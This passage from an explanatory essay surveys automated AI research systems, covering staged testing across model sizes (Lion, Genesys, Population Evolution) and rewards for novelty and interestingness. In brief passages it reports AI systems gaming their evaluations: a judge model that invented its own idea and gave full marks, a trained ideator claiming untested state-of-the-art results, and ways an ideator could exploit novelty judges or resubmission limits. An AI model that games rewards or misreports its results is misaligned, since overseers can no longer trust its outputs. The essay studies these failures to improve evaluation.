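An early automated search shows why ideas need to be selected in stages. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023; not the Chen in the Anthropic study) searched for a better optimizer by randomly changing a short program for AdamW. Each candidate trained small models for at most 20 minutes on one Google TPU chip, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. The training runs that the search was meant to improve could be more than 10,000 times larger than these tests.

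The researchers therefore retested promising programs on a task ten times larger than the original, and only those that beat the baseline moved on to a task a hundred times larger.

They also tracked how the search's best programs did on a task about 500 times larger. At some point, performance on the larger task began to fall while the search score kept rising, which they call *meta-overfitting*. This began about 15% of the way through one search and 90% of the way through another, and the second search found the better program. It began early in about half of 50 searches. Much of the apparent progress in those searches was therefore useless or harmful at larger scale.

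The program they chose, after removing steps that made no difference, is called Lion:

update = sign(0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient)

new momentum = 0.99 × momentum + 0.01 × gradient

At each step, Lion moves every weight up or down by the same amount, apart from weight decay. It stores one running average per weight where AdamW stores two, so it needs less memory. It also needs a lower learning rate and more weight decay than AdamW, so retesting it with AdamW's settings would have put it at a disadvantage.

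Lion worked well on much larger tasks than the ones that produced it. It raised the accuracy of an 87-million-parameter image classifier from 75.5% to 77.4%, though only from 80.1% to 80.8% when training also used heavily altered images. On language models trained with 300 billion tokens, its advantage over Adafactor, another standard optimizer, shrank as the models grew:

| Gain from Lion, in points | 1.1B parameters | 2.1B | 7.5B |
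|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 3 generation tasks | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average of 21 understanding tasks | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In smaller experiments on a collection of books, however, Lion's speed-up over AdamW grew from 1.5 times at 336 million parameters to 2 times at 731 million. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Lion and AdamW did not differ significantly on some large language and image-text datasets. Google used Lion in production to train a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

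Lion has not become the standard choice for language models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, praises Lion's simplicity but says that optimizers discovered on small tasks need especially careful validation across model sizes. Of the two later systems described next, one trains its language models with AdamW and the other with Muon.

### Genesys and its ladder of model sizes

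Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, applied staged promotion to whole architectures. In their system, Genesys, language-model agents redesign the block of computation that a language model repeats in every layer. The search starts from five human designs, including the transformer. The number of runs falls as the models grow:

| Parameters | Runs | Estimated GPU-hours per run | Estimated total GPU-hours |
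|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 1,000 | 1.0 | 967 |
| 31 million | 400 | 1.9 | 777 |
| 70 million | 150 | 4.5 | 669 |
| 125 million | 40 | 19.5 | 780 |

The four stages total about 3,200 GPU-hours, compared with about 19,500 for running 1,000 designs at 125 million parameters. The plan also included five runs at 350 million parameters.

Genesys allows more runs at larger sizes as small runs accumulate, rather than waiting for one stage to finish before starting the next. It usually gives these larger runs to high-scoring designs, but about 15% of the time it picks from the lower-scoring ones, which gives some early failures a second chance. However, it uses the same learning rate for every design of a given size, which puts designs that need a different rate at a disadvantage.

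In the final results, at 350 million parameters, the best of the five selected designs only slightly outscored the transformer, averaging 61.81 on nine benchmarks against 61.78. One of those benchmarks has only 71 questions, so a single answer changes the average by 0.16, five times the winning margin. The other four designs scored below the transformer. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that their designs came first on six of the nine benchmarks, but those six wins are spread over all five designs.

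Their results also show how much rankings can change over a small increase in size. The five new and five human designs have a rank correlation of 0.68 between 125 million and 350 million parameters, and the best design at the smaller size came fifth at the larger.

### Population Evolution

*Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding set of tests. Its system, Population Evolution, was built at Meta and runs five searches at once that share results. In the language-model experiment, the model always starts from the same design with 185 million parameters, and only the amount of training text increases. König and colleagues call this kind of test under-training. It can show whether a gain persists with longer training, but not in a larger model.

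An idea has to pass four tests, each measured as a relative improvement in average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Test | Share of the training text | Improvement required |
|---|---|---|
| The search that proposed it | 2% or 5% | 2% |
| The other four searches' data | 2% or 5% | 1% on at least two |
| Two intermediate datasets | About 10% | 2% on both |
| Full run | 100% (97 billion tokens) | 1% |

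For comparison, the researchers used the same total compute for five searches that tested every idea in a full run. Each of these searches ran for only 14 rounds, compared with 100 for each search on small datasets. None of the 70 ideas from these searches reached the 1% target, and the best gained 0.92%. With staged promotion, 13 of 39 ideas reached the target, and the best raised accuracy from 40.25% to 41.25%, a relative gain of 2.48%.

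So staged promotion found better ideas with the same compute. All 39 ideas had gained at least 2% on both intermediate datasets, but only a third gained at least 1% in the full run (five runs returned no score).

A small test can rank two versions in the wrong order. The winning idea averages the weights over roughly the last 20% of training. On the 5% dataset where the search found it, it did 1.17% worse than the version it was based on, but in the full run it did 0.28% better. A search that kept only the version with the higher small-run score would have discarded it.

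A similar experiment on models that read both images and text had a much higher success rate. Of 61 promoted ideas, 57 passed the full run, compared with 12 of 100 for direct search. But Peng and colleagues had tuned the baselines for the smaller datasets, not for the full run. The full run's learning rate was about a fifth of the rates tuned for the intermediate datasets, so some ideas may have succeeded by compensating for poor settings. The researchers also ran each method only once per experiment, so it is hard to know how much the results would differ in another search.

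Three other experiments shared results between related tasks, retested the promoted ideas on a larger task, and then tried the selected ideas on data that had played no part in the search:

- For predicting how long people watch a video, all five designs tested reduced the error on a new dataset, by 1.0% to 1.4%. The best design of all came from a search that did not share results, and reduced it by 1.8%.
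- For predicting which videos people will click on, every design beat the baseline, but by at most 0.07 points on a measure that varied by about 0.1 between seeds.
- For training models to write code, the best promoted design had improved a 3-billion-parameter model's results by 6.64%. On 632 new problems, both promoted designs did slightly worse than the unmodified method, solving 23.10% and 22.57% against its 23.26%.

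The coding result shows that a test on a larger model can't replace a test on new data. The larger-scale test had only 423 problems, so a few lucky answers could push a design over the threshold. The small runs were even noisier. Their largest gain, 32%, came from solving 15 of 408 problems when the baseline solved about 11.

### A rule that changes must work at every depth

Karpathy's nanochat project accepts a change only if it works at different model depths. Training a 12-layer model takes about five minutes, so contributors can test an idea at that size before trying it on the leaderboard's 24- or 26-layer models, which take about three hours to train.

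The rule encourages people to propose formulas instead of fixed values. nanochat's original batch size of half a million tokens suited a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million, so the developers made the program calculate the batch size from the depth. An automated search could likewise require a formula for each new setting and score it at two or three depths.

A rule like this guards against ideas whose gains fade with scale, but it can also discard ideas that help only larger models. An idea that hurts a 12-layer model and helps a 26-layer one would fail, even if the larger model is the one people want to train. Reporting the gain at each depth would at least let readers see such ideas.

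### Putting scale inside the reward

A more ambitious approach is to train the ideator itself on results from several sizes, in line with the suggestion by Si and colleagues that systems might optimise for ideas that generalise and scale. Their nanoGPT experiment gives a sense of the cost. It scored 128 ideas in each of 68 rounds, which takes about 29,000 GPU-hours if every run lasts the full 25 minutes. Adding larger runs for every idea, at the GPU prices assumed earlier, gives these totals:

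| Compute per idea, relative to the original run | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,000 | $44,000–87,000 | 28 hours |
| 1 and 10 | 319,000 | $0.5–1 million | 13 days |
| 1, 10 and 100 | 3.2 million | $5–10 million | 131 days |

The largest option would be too expensive for most university groups, but it would cost only 0.1% to 0.2% of OpenAI's estimated spending on research and development compute in 2024. For a large company, the delay may matter more than the cost, because the ideator would wait almost two days for each round's results.

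Giving larger runs only to the top 5% of each round, or about six ideas, would take much less compute. If each of the six got ten times the compute, the round's total would rise by just under half. But the ideator could learn little from six noisy results per round. After a diversity collapse like the one at Stanford, most of the six would also test the same thing.

Another problem with rewarding the other 122 ideas by their small-run scores is that slow starters would still earn low rewards, so training would make the ideator less likely to propose ideas like them. Ordinary staged promotion also loses slow starters, but it doesn't discourage the ideator from proposing more. Giving some larger runs to random ideas would reduce the bias against slow starters, but would leave even fewer results for the promising ideas.

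Evolutionary search can make better use of a few large-scale results, since it needs only one good idea to build on. Genesys averages a design's scores over all the sizes tested so far when it decides which designs to modify. Population Evolution gives the language models that propose new ideas feedback from the intermediate datasets, but not from the full runs. Peng and colleagues withheld the full-run results so that a few early successes wouldn't push all five searches towards similar designs.

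No one seems to have published a case of training an ideator's weights on results from several scales. Recent work on rewards for ideators has mostly replaced experiments with judgements of the written idea, which take fewer resources. *IdeaReward* (2026) trains models to score research ideas, and *Debate as Reward* (2026) trains an ideator by reinforcement learning, with a group of language-model judges deciding the reward. During development of the second system, one judge made up its own idea, compared that idea with the target paper's abstract, found a good match and gave the ideator full marks.

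## Rewarding novelty, diversity and interestingness

Held-out benchmarks and larger runs test an idea after a search has found it. Si and colleagues also suggested changing what the search looks for, by rewarding novelty or interestingness as well as effectiveness. Proposals of this kind have at least three different aims:

| Aim | What the idea is compared with | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Published work | Distance between texts, or a language-model judge that searches the literature |
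| Diversity | Other ideas in the same search | Word overlap, or the spread of ideas over kinds of method |
| Interestingness | What people value in research | A language model's opinion, or a model trained on reviews, citations or ratings |

Novelty, diversity and interestingness are separate aims, and an idea can meet one without meeting the others. Setting the learning rate from the day's weather forecast would be novel, but few researchers would find it interesting. Weight averaging is decades old, so it isn't novel, but it would add diversity to a search that had only changed learning rates.

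### Why search for anything except a high score

The theoretical case comes largely from work on evolving robots. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. When they rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, the search kept producing robots that got stuck in dead ends near it, and it solved a hard maze in only 3 of 40 runs. They then ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new:

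novelty = average distance to the nearest end points of other robots, past and present

This version solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. The route to the exit first led away from it, so a search that accepted only progress towards the exit could not find the route.

Novelty search worked partly because a closed maze has a limited number of places to go. It lost its advantage when Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, because robots could always find somewhere new outside. The space of possible research ideas is more like the open maze.

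*Quality-diversity* methods, which Lehman and Stanley helped to develop, still select partly for good scores. They sort candidates by kind and keep the best of each, so a new optimizer competes with other optimizers and not with the best data recipe. In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues used one to build a collection of thousands of different gaits for a six-legged robot. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot took less than two minutes to find a gait that still worked by trying a few from the collection.

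That experiment is the closest the theory comes to a claim about transfer. Nobody knew in advance which gaits would still work after the damage, so the damaged robot had to test them. Research ideas might work the same way. Suppose a search ends with ten finalists, each with a 30% chance of working at larger scale. If they are all variants of one idea and succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one works is 30%. If they succeed or fail independently, it is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Variety therefore makes a retest more likely to find at least one idea that works at larger scale. It doesn't make the typical idea more general, because on average three of the ten work in both cases.

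Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued since the early 1990s for a measure of interestingness based on *learning progress*:

interest = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning

One measure of interestingness scores an experiment highly if its result improves the agent's predictions. Random noise and familiar facts score zero, because noise can't be predicted and familiar facts leave nothing to learn. But an agent that learns the quirks of one validation set also gets better at predicting its own validation scores, so this measure can reward knowledge that is useless elsewhere.

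A system rewarded for learning progress can also spend its time on trivial variations of a task, because each is different enough to teach it a little. In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune added a language model that judges which learnable tasks are interesting, given what the agent can already do. In simulated environments that they had filled with dull variants, agents trained this way learned more than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. The method uses the language model in place of human judgement, so the model's blind spots affect which tasks the agent trains on.

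These methods are meant to keep a search from getting stuck, but none of them by itself favours discoveries that work in settings the search didn't include.

### Judging distance from earlier work

The cheapest way to measure novelty uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists:

novelty = 1 − highest similarity to any earlier paper

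Embeddings capture subject matter better than originality. *IdeaReward*, which trains a model to score research ideas, uses embeddings to find papers on the same subject, but it still treats papers with a similarity above 0.95 as separate ideas of different quality. An ideator could also get a high embedding-based novelty score by describing a known method, such as weight averaging, in the vocabulary of fluid dynamics.

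A language model with access to the literature can compare what the methods actually do. In Anthropic's August study of alignment failures, Chen and colleagues asked such judges for two scores from 1 to 100. *Dissimilarity* is how far a method lies from published ones. *Surprise* is how unlikely a researcher who knew the literature would have been to think of it. The judges had to name the papers they compared and ignore whether the method worked. Three Claude models judged each idea twice:

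| Average score | Dissimilarity | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ideas from human researchers | 45 | 42 |
| 30 typical ideas from the agents | 37 | 33 |
| 7 winning methods from the agents | 42 | 36 |

An idea doesn't have to be surprising to transfer. The winning methods outperformed the untrained models on the hidden benchmarks, yet their average surprise score is 36. On the judges' scale, a score of 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques.

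Judges of this kind can mistake published ideas for novel ones. For a "novelty attack", *IdeaReward* took 50 ideas from papers published in 2025, removed identifying details and gave them to four automated evaluators. The evaluators rated between 42% and 100% of the ideas as novel. Two could search the web, and they found the original paper for only 14% and 48% of the ideas. A third, which used a database of papers, retrieved the original for 80% of the ideas and still rated every one of them novel. An ideator trained on such a judge could therefore receive the maximum reward for reproducing ideas that have already been published.

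### A novelty filter on two searches

Chen and colleagues also repeated the searches for sycophancy and power seeking with a requirement that proposals be original. The agents could train a model only if a Claude Sonnet 5 judge rated the proposal above 60 for surprise. A rejected proposal used up one of the agent's turns, but the agent could resubmit without limit. The agents were still trying to raise the same score as before.

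| Winning method | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Dissimilarity | 47 | 57 | 47 | 69 |
| Gap closed on the climbed benchmarks | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |

The rise in surprise was expected because the filter selected for it. Dissimilarity also rose, although the filter did not use it, so the new winners seem less conventional. The filter did not lower the benchmark scores, possibly because the agents had been choosing similar methods out of habit. Without the filter, 95% of the methods for power-seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers, and the methods for sycophancy were even more uniform.

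The behavioural audits, which no search had optimised for, gave mixed results. On power seeking, the winner filtered for originality was far safer than the ordinary winner in conversations of every length. On sycophancy, the filtered winner was less safe than the ordinary one and barely better than the untrained model, although it scored 11 points higher than the ordinary winner on the benchmarks the search had optimised.

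Each comparison involves only one search with the filter, so the 11-point gain could be chance, and so could the direction of either audit result. In a separate set of sycophancy experiments, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' working environment, and single runs ended anywhere from 17.1% to 29.4%. They say that repeated runs under the same conditions differ by more than the gaps between those results.

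Unlimited resubmission also weakens the filter. If a proposal deserves a surprise rating of 55 and the judge's ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5, it has a 16% chance of passing on the first attempt but about an 82% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Setting a fixed limit on resubmissions or averaging several ratings would make this harder to exploit.

### Variety within a search

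A system can reward diversity without consulting the literature at all. To counter the diversity collapse in their reinforcement-learning experiment, Si and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty based on *Jaccard similarity*, which measures how many words two texts share:

similarity = number of words in both texts ÷ number of words in either text

They compared each new idea with those from the previous round. The average similarity stayed steady during training, so the ideator kept varying its wording. Effectiveness rose in the early rounds, but not much faster than without the penalty. They did not try the penalty on nanoGPT, where they measured the collapse most clearly.

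Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two ideas differ. "Replace RMSNorm with LayerNorm" and "Replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm" contain the same words, so their similarity is 1, although they propose opposite changes. "Average the weights over the last thousand steps" and "Keep a running mean of the parameters during training" describe almost the same change but share only one of their 15 distinct words, so the easiest way to avoid a penalty on word overlap is to reword an old idea.

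Anthropic's studies sort ideas into families of methods instead, such as self-training or data filtering, and measure how evenly the search uses them. If a fraction *p* of the ideas belongs to each family, then:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

When ideas are spread evenly across eight families, the entropy is 3 bits. If ten of the last eleven ideas belong to one family and the other to a second, it is 0.44 bits. Rewording an idea doesn't change the entropy, but grouping the ideas into different families can. An agent could also raise it by proposing ideas from neglected families without developing them.

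In the April study of weak-to-strong supervision, Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that had different, loosely worded research directions with nine that had none. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training. The directed agents kept exploring a wider range, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

This is the best evidence that variety helps a search, though it compares only one team of each kind, and the directions may have helped simply because they contained good suggestions. Their vagueness also seems to have helped, since the agents did much worse when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. That pool again leaned heavily towards self-training, and many of its ideas sounded principled but didn't work.

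In the August study, Chen and colleagues found no such benefit in an experiment on jailbreaks. They compared teams that started from five different human ideas, teams that shared one human idea, and teams that had none, with seven runs of each. The five-idea teams began with more variety than the shared-idea teams (1.9 bits against 1.5). The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits in the second half of each run. Their scores were statistically indistinguishable, though the teams given no ideas scored slightly higher.

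That result may not contradict the April one. The directed agents in April stayed varied, while those in August started from different ideas but soon converged on the same family. They were free to abandon their assigned ideas, and a shared leaderboard made it easy to switch to whatever was scoring best. The jailbreak experiment therefore shows that a varied start isn't enough, but it didn't test lasting variety.

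Across all ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did. They also describe the early, exploratory part of each run as the productive part, because scores reached about 80% of their final value in the first quarter. This timing is weak evidence that exploration caused the progress, because average diversity fell only slightly over the runs and most searches improve fastest at the beginning.

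Both studies measured these effects on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing for. The April transfer test did not compare ideas from directed and undirected teams, so it is still unknown whether a more varied search produces ideas that work more widely.

### Rewards learned from people

Interestingness is harder to define than novelty or diversity, so several groups have tried to learn it from human decisions. Examples from 2026 include *IdeaReward*, *Debate as Reward*, *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan) and *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues).

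| Work | What earns a high reward | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate as Reward* | Proposing the same method as an accepted conference paper | Ratings of proposals by language models and experts |
| Kale and colleagues | A high predicted citation rate | Language models compared proposals with published ideas |
| *IdeaReward* | Resembling ideas that reviewers, citations or synthetic comparisons favoured | Predicting reviews, citations and expert choices |
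| Gu and colleagues | Matching one researcher's taste, minus penalties for poor quality | The researcher chose between two proposals |

All four evaluate written proposals without running the proposed experiments. This is a serious gap, because in the earlier study of 43 executed projects, ratings of a proposal only weakly predicted ratings of the finished work.

*Debate as Reward* gives an ideator a research question from an accepted paper, then a reward of 1 if the proposed method matches the paper's and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this design because language models recognise similarity more reliably than novelty. The reward therefore favours ideas that have already been published, though only after the ideator's training data ended. A small committee of language models decides whether the methods match. On a test set labelled by experts, every match it accepted was real, but it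 recognised only 30% of the real matches. Such a judge is hard to cheat, but the ideator gets no reward for most of its correct answers or for a better solution than the paper's.

On 30 open questions from doctoral students, experts rated the trained model's ideas 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for expected effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model's. Some of the gain may come from selection, because the trained system wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it scored as most novel.

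Of these signals, citation counts are the most relevant to generalisation, because people who cite a method have sometimes tried it on their own problems. Kale and colleagues sorted about 100,000 computer-science papers into five levels by citations per year and trained a model to predict the level from a paper's research goal and idea. It chose the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5. They then used its predictions to train an ideator.

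Part of that accuracy probably comes from recognising popular goals. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the model could predict citations fairly well from the goal alone. During reinforcement learning, however, the ideator proposes several ideas for the same goal, and the reward has to be highest for the best one. Accuracy measured across different goals doesn't show that the reward can separate good ideas from bad ones when they share a goal.

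The share of ideas that a majority of three language models judged to have high potential impact rose from 30.66% for the original model to 51.66% for the trained one. All three judges found that training helped, but they differed widely on how good the ideas were. GPT-4.1 approved 81.8% of the trained model's ideas, while GPT-5.1 approved 19.9%.

One of the published examples suggests that the judges were rewarding specificity. When asked for a way to detect fake faces, the trained model described a new network and added that it would "achieve state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets". The evaluation praised the proposal for being more specific than the alternatives, though nobody had built or tested the network. Invented results and technical detail are easy to add to a written idea, and a reward calculated without running the experiment can't penalise them as a failed run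 would.

Gu and colleagues designed their reward with this problem in mind. A separate model rewrites every idea in neutral language before the taste model scores it, and another judge deducts points if the proposal presents expected results as facts, repackages earlier work or would be hard to carry out.

Their taste models also show how much interestingness depends on who is judging. Two doctoral students and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, and the researchers trained a separate model on each rater's ratings. The model trained on one student's ratings ordered about 75% of pairs the way the other student did. The model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings matched the two students on 54% and 46% of pairs, about the same as guessing. Two people are too few to settle how well language models represent human taste in general, but the result is a reason for caution about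 methods such as OMNI that rely on them to do so.

The students preferred ideas from their own tailored models to GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons, which could easily be luck. The language-model raters chose the tailored models' ideas in 56.6% to 68.4% of 76 comparisons.

A preference learned from one source may not carry over to another. In *IdeaReward*'s tests, a judge trained on citations ordered 60.6% of pairs correctly by citations but only 51.6% by peer review. IdeaReward's own model, trained on several sources, ordered 72.4% correctly by citations and 67.8% by peer review. Such a model could help a laboratory decide which proposals to run first, as long as the laboratory treats the ranking as a guess about what people will like.

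### The cost in feasibility

Original ideas tend to be harder to carry out. Li and colleagues built this tension into an ideator in 2024, in *Learning to Generate Research Idea with Dynamic Control*, with separate rewards for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness and a way to adjust the balance between them. *Debate as Reward* later compared their system, its own and several others on questions from a machine-learning conference:

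| System | Novelty, head to head | Feasibility, head to head | Novelty, rated alone | Feasibility, rated alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.15 | 5.00 | 3.77 | 4.02 |
| Li and colleagues' system | 3.32 | 1.10 | 3.89 | 4.02 |
| *Debate as Reward*, best of ten | 5.00 | 1.68 | 4.28 | 3.92 |

When the language-model judge rated each idea alone, novelty rose by about half a point and feasibility fell by a tenth of a point. The experts' ratings also show a gain in novelty, of 0.60, and a smaller loss in feasibility, of 0.16. The trade-off looks extreme in direct comparisons, but those scores are stretched so that the best system gets close to 5 and the worst close to 1, even if they differ only slightly.

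Because a crash scores zero, even a modest drop in feasibility can noticeably lower an idea's average reward. In the earlier nanoGPT example, the ambitious idea's average reward was less than half that of the safe tweak. A novelty bonus given only when the ambitious idea runs would have to be about 0.41 to make the two averages equal. That is more than the unmodified program's score, so the reward would push the ideator far more toward looking original than toward lowering the loss.

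A novelty gate, which rejects ideas judged unoriginal, avoids having to choose the size of a novelty bonus. CliffSearch (2026), an evolutionary system built from language-model agents, makes a reviewer's verdict on originality a condition of selection, alongside correctness and the benchmark score. The novelty filter in the August study works similarly. The measured score can then determine which of the remaining ideas to select. But a gate still depends on the judge's accuracy, and it discards unoriginal ideas even if they would have worked.

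### Rewarding the best of several ideas

Another remedy, which needs no judge, is to reward an ideator for its best proposal instead of the average of its proposals. Si and colleagues compare their result to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts can stagnate or fall even as its average score improves. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), Christian Walder and Deep Karkhanis show how to train a model directly on the expected best score among *k* attempts.

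With the same invented success rates as before, suppose that an ideator proposes *k* ideas of one kind and keeps the best. If ideas of that kind fail independently, the average best score is:

score if it runs × (1 − chance of failure^*k*)

| Ideas proposed (*k*) | All safe tweaks | All ambitious ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2923 | 0.1274 |
| 4 | 0.3077 | 0.2771 |
| 7 | 0.3077 | 0.3095 |
| 16 | 0.3077 | 0.3183 |

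In groups of seven or more ideas, ambitious ideas are the better choice, although more than half of their programs still crash. Training on the best score in a group also encourages variety without measuring it. If a group already contains seven safe tweaks, an eighth adds almost nothing to the best score, while one ambitious idea adds 0.0043 on average. This kind of training should therefore help with the problem in the Stanford experiment, where the average score rose but the best score did not.

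Rewarding the best of several ideas doesn't help with transfer, because it would still favour an idea that suits only one validation set or speeds up only short runs. It also makes the optimizer's curse worse. An ideator whose ideas were all worthless could double its best apparent gain by proposing ideas whose measured results are twice as noisy. Training on the average creates no such incentive, because luck cancels out over many samples.

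A possible correction is to pick the winner with one measurement and base the reward on another, such as a new run on a different dataset. Luck in the first measurement would not increase the reward, and an idea would have to work on both datasets to be rewarded. Testing the final ideas would require a third dataset.

### Whether taste is more than diversity

Researchers often say that AI systems lack *research taste*, the ability to tell which directions are worth pursuing. Wen and colleagues argue that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether a system needs taste or just diversity, since it could try many directions and keep the ones that work. In their own problem, for example, they say that estimating the probability that each label is correct sounds elegant but may do worse than plain self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs.

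The agents' results give this view some support. Overlap Density, an idea the researchers call alien, keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the data. It recovered 75% of the performance gap, about three times as much as the best method the researchers had tuned by hand. Someone judging ideas by taste might have rejected it. In the August study, starting from an experienced researcher's idea gave the agents no advantage.

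The argument depends on being able to run many experiments. An agent that can test hundreds of ideas at half an hour each has little need to choose them well. A laboratory that can do only five large runs has to choose, and scores from small runs are an unreliable guide to which ideas will work in large ones. Suppose 1% of the available ideas would work at full scale. Five picked at random would have about a 5% chance of including one that works. If taste raised the success rate of the chosen ideas to 5%, that chance would rise to about 23%.

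Nobody seems to have checked whether any measure of novelty or interestingness can do this. The data for a first test already exist. In the Population Evolution experiment on language models, 39 ideas passed the smaller tests, and 13 of them reached the target in the full run. Judges could rate the 39 written descriptions without seeing the results, and the researchers could then compare both the ratings and the small-run scores with the full-run results.
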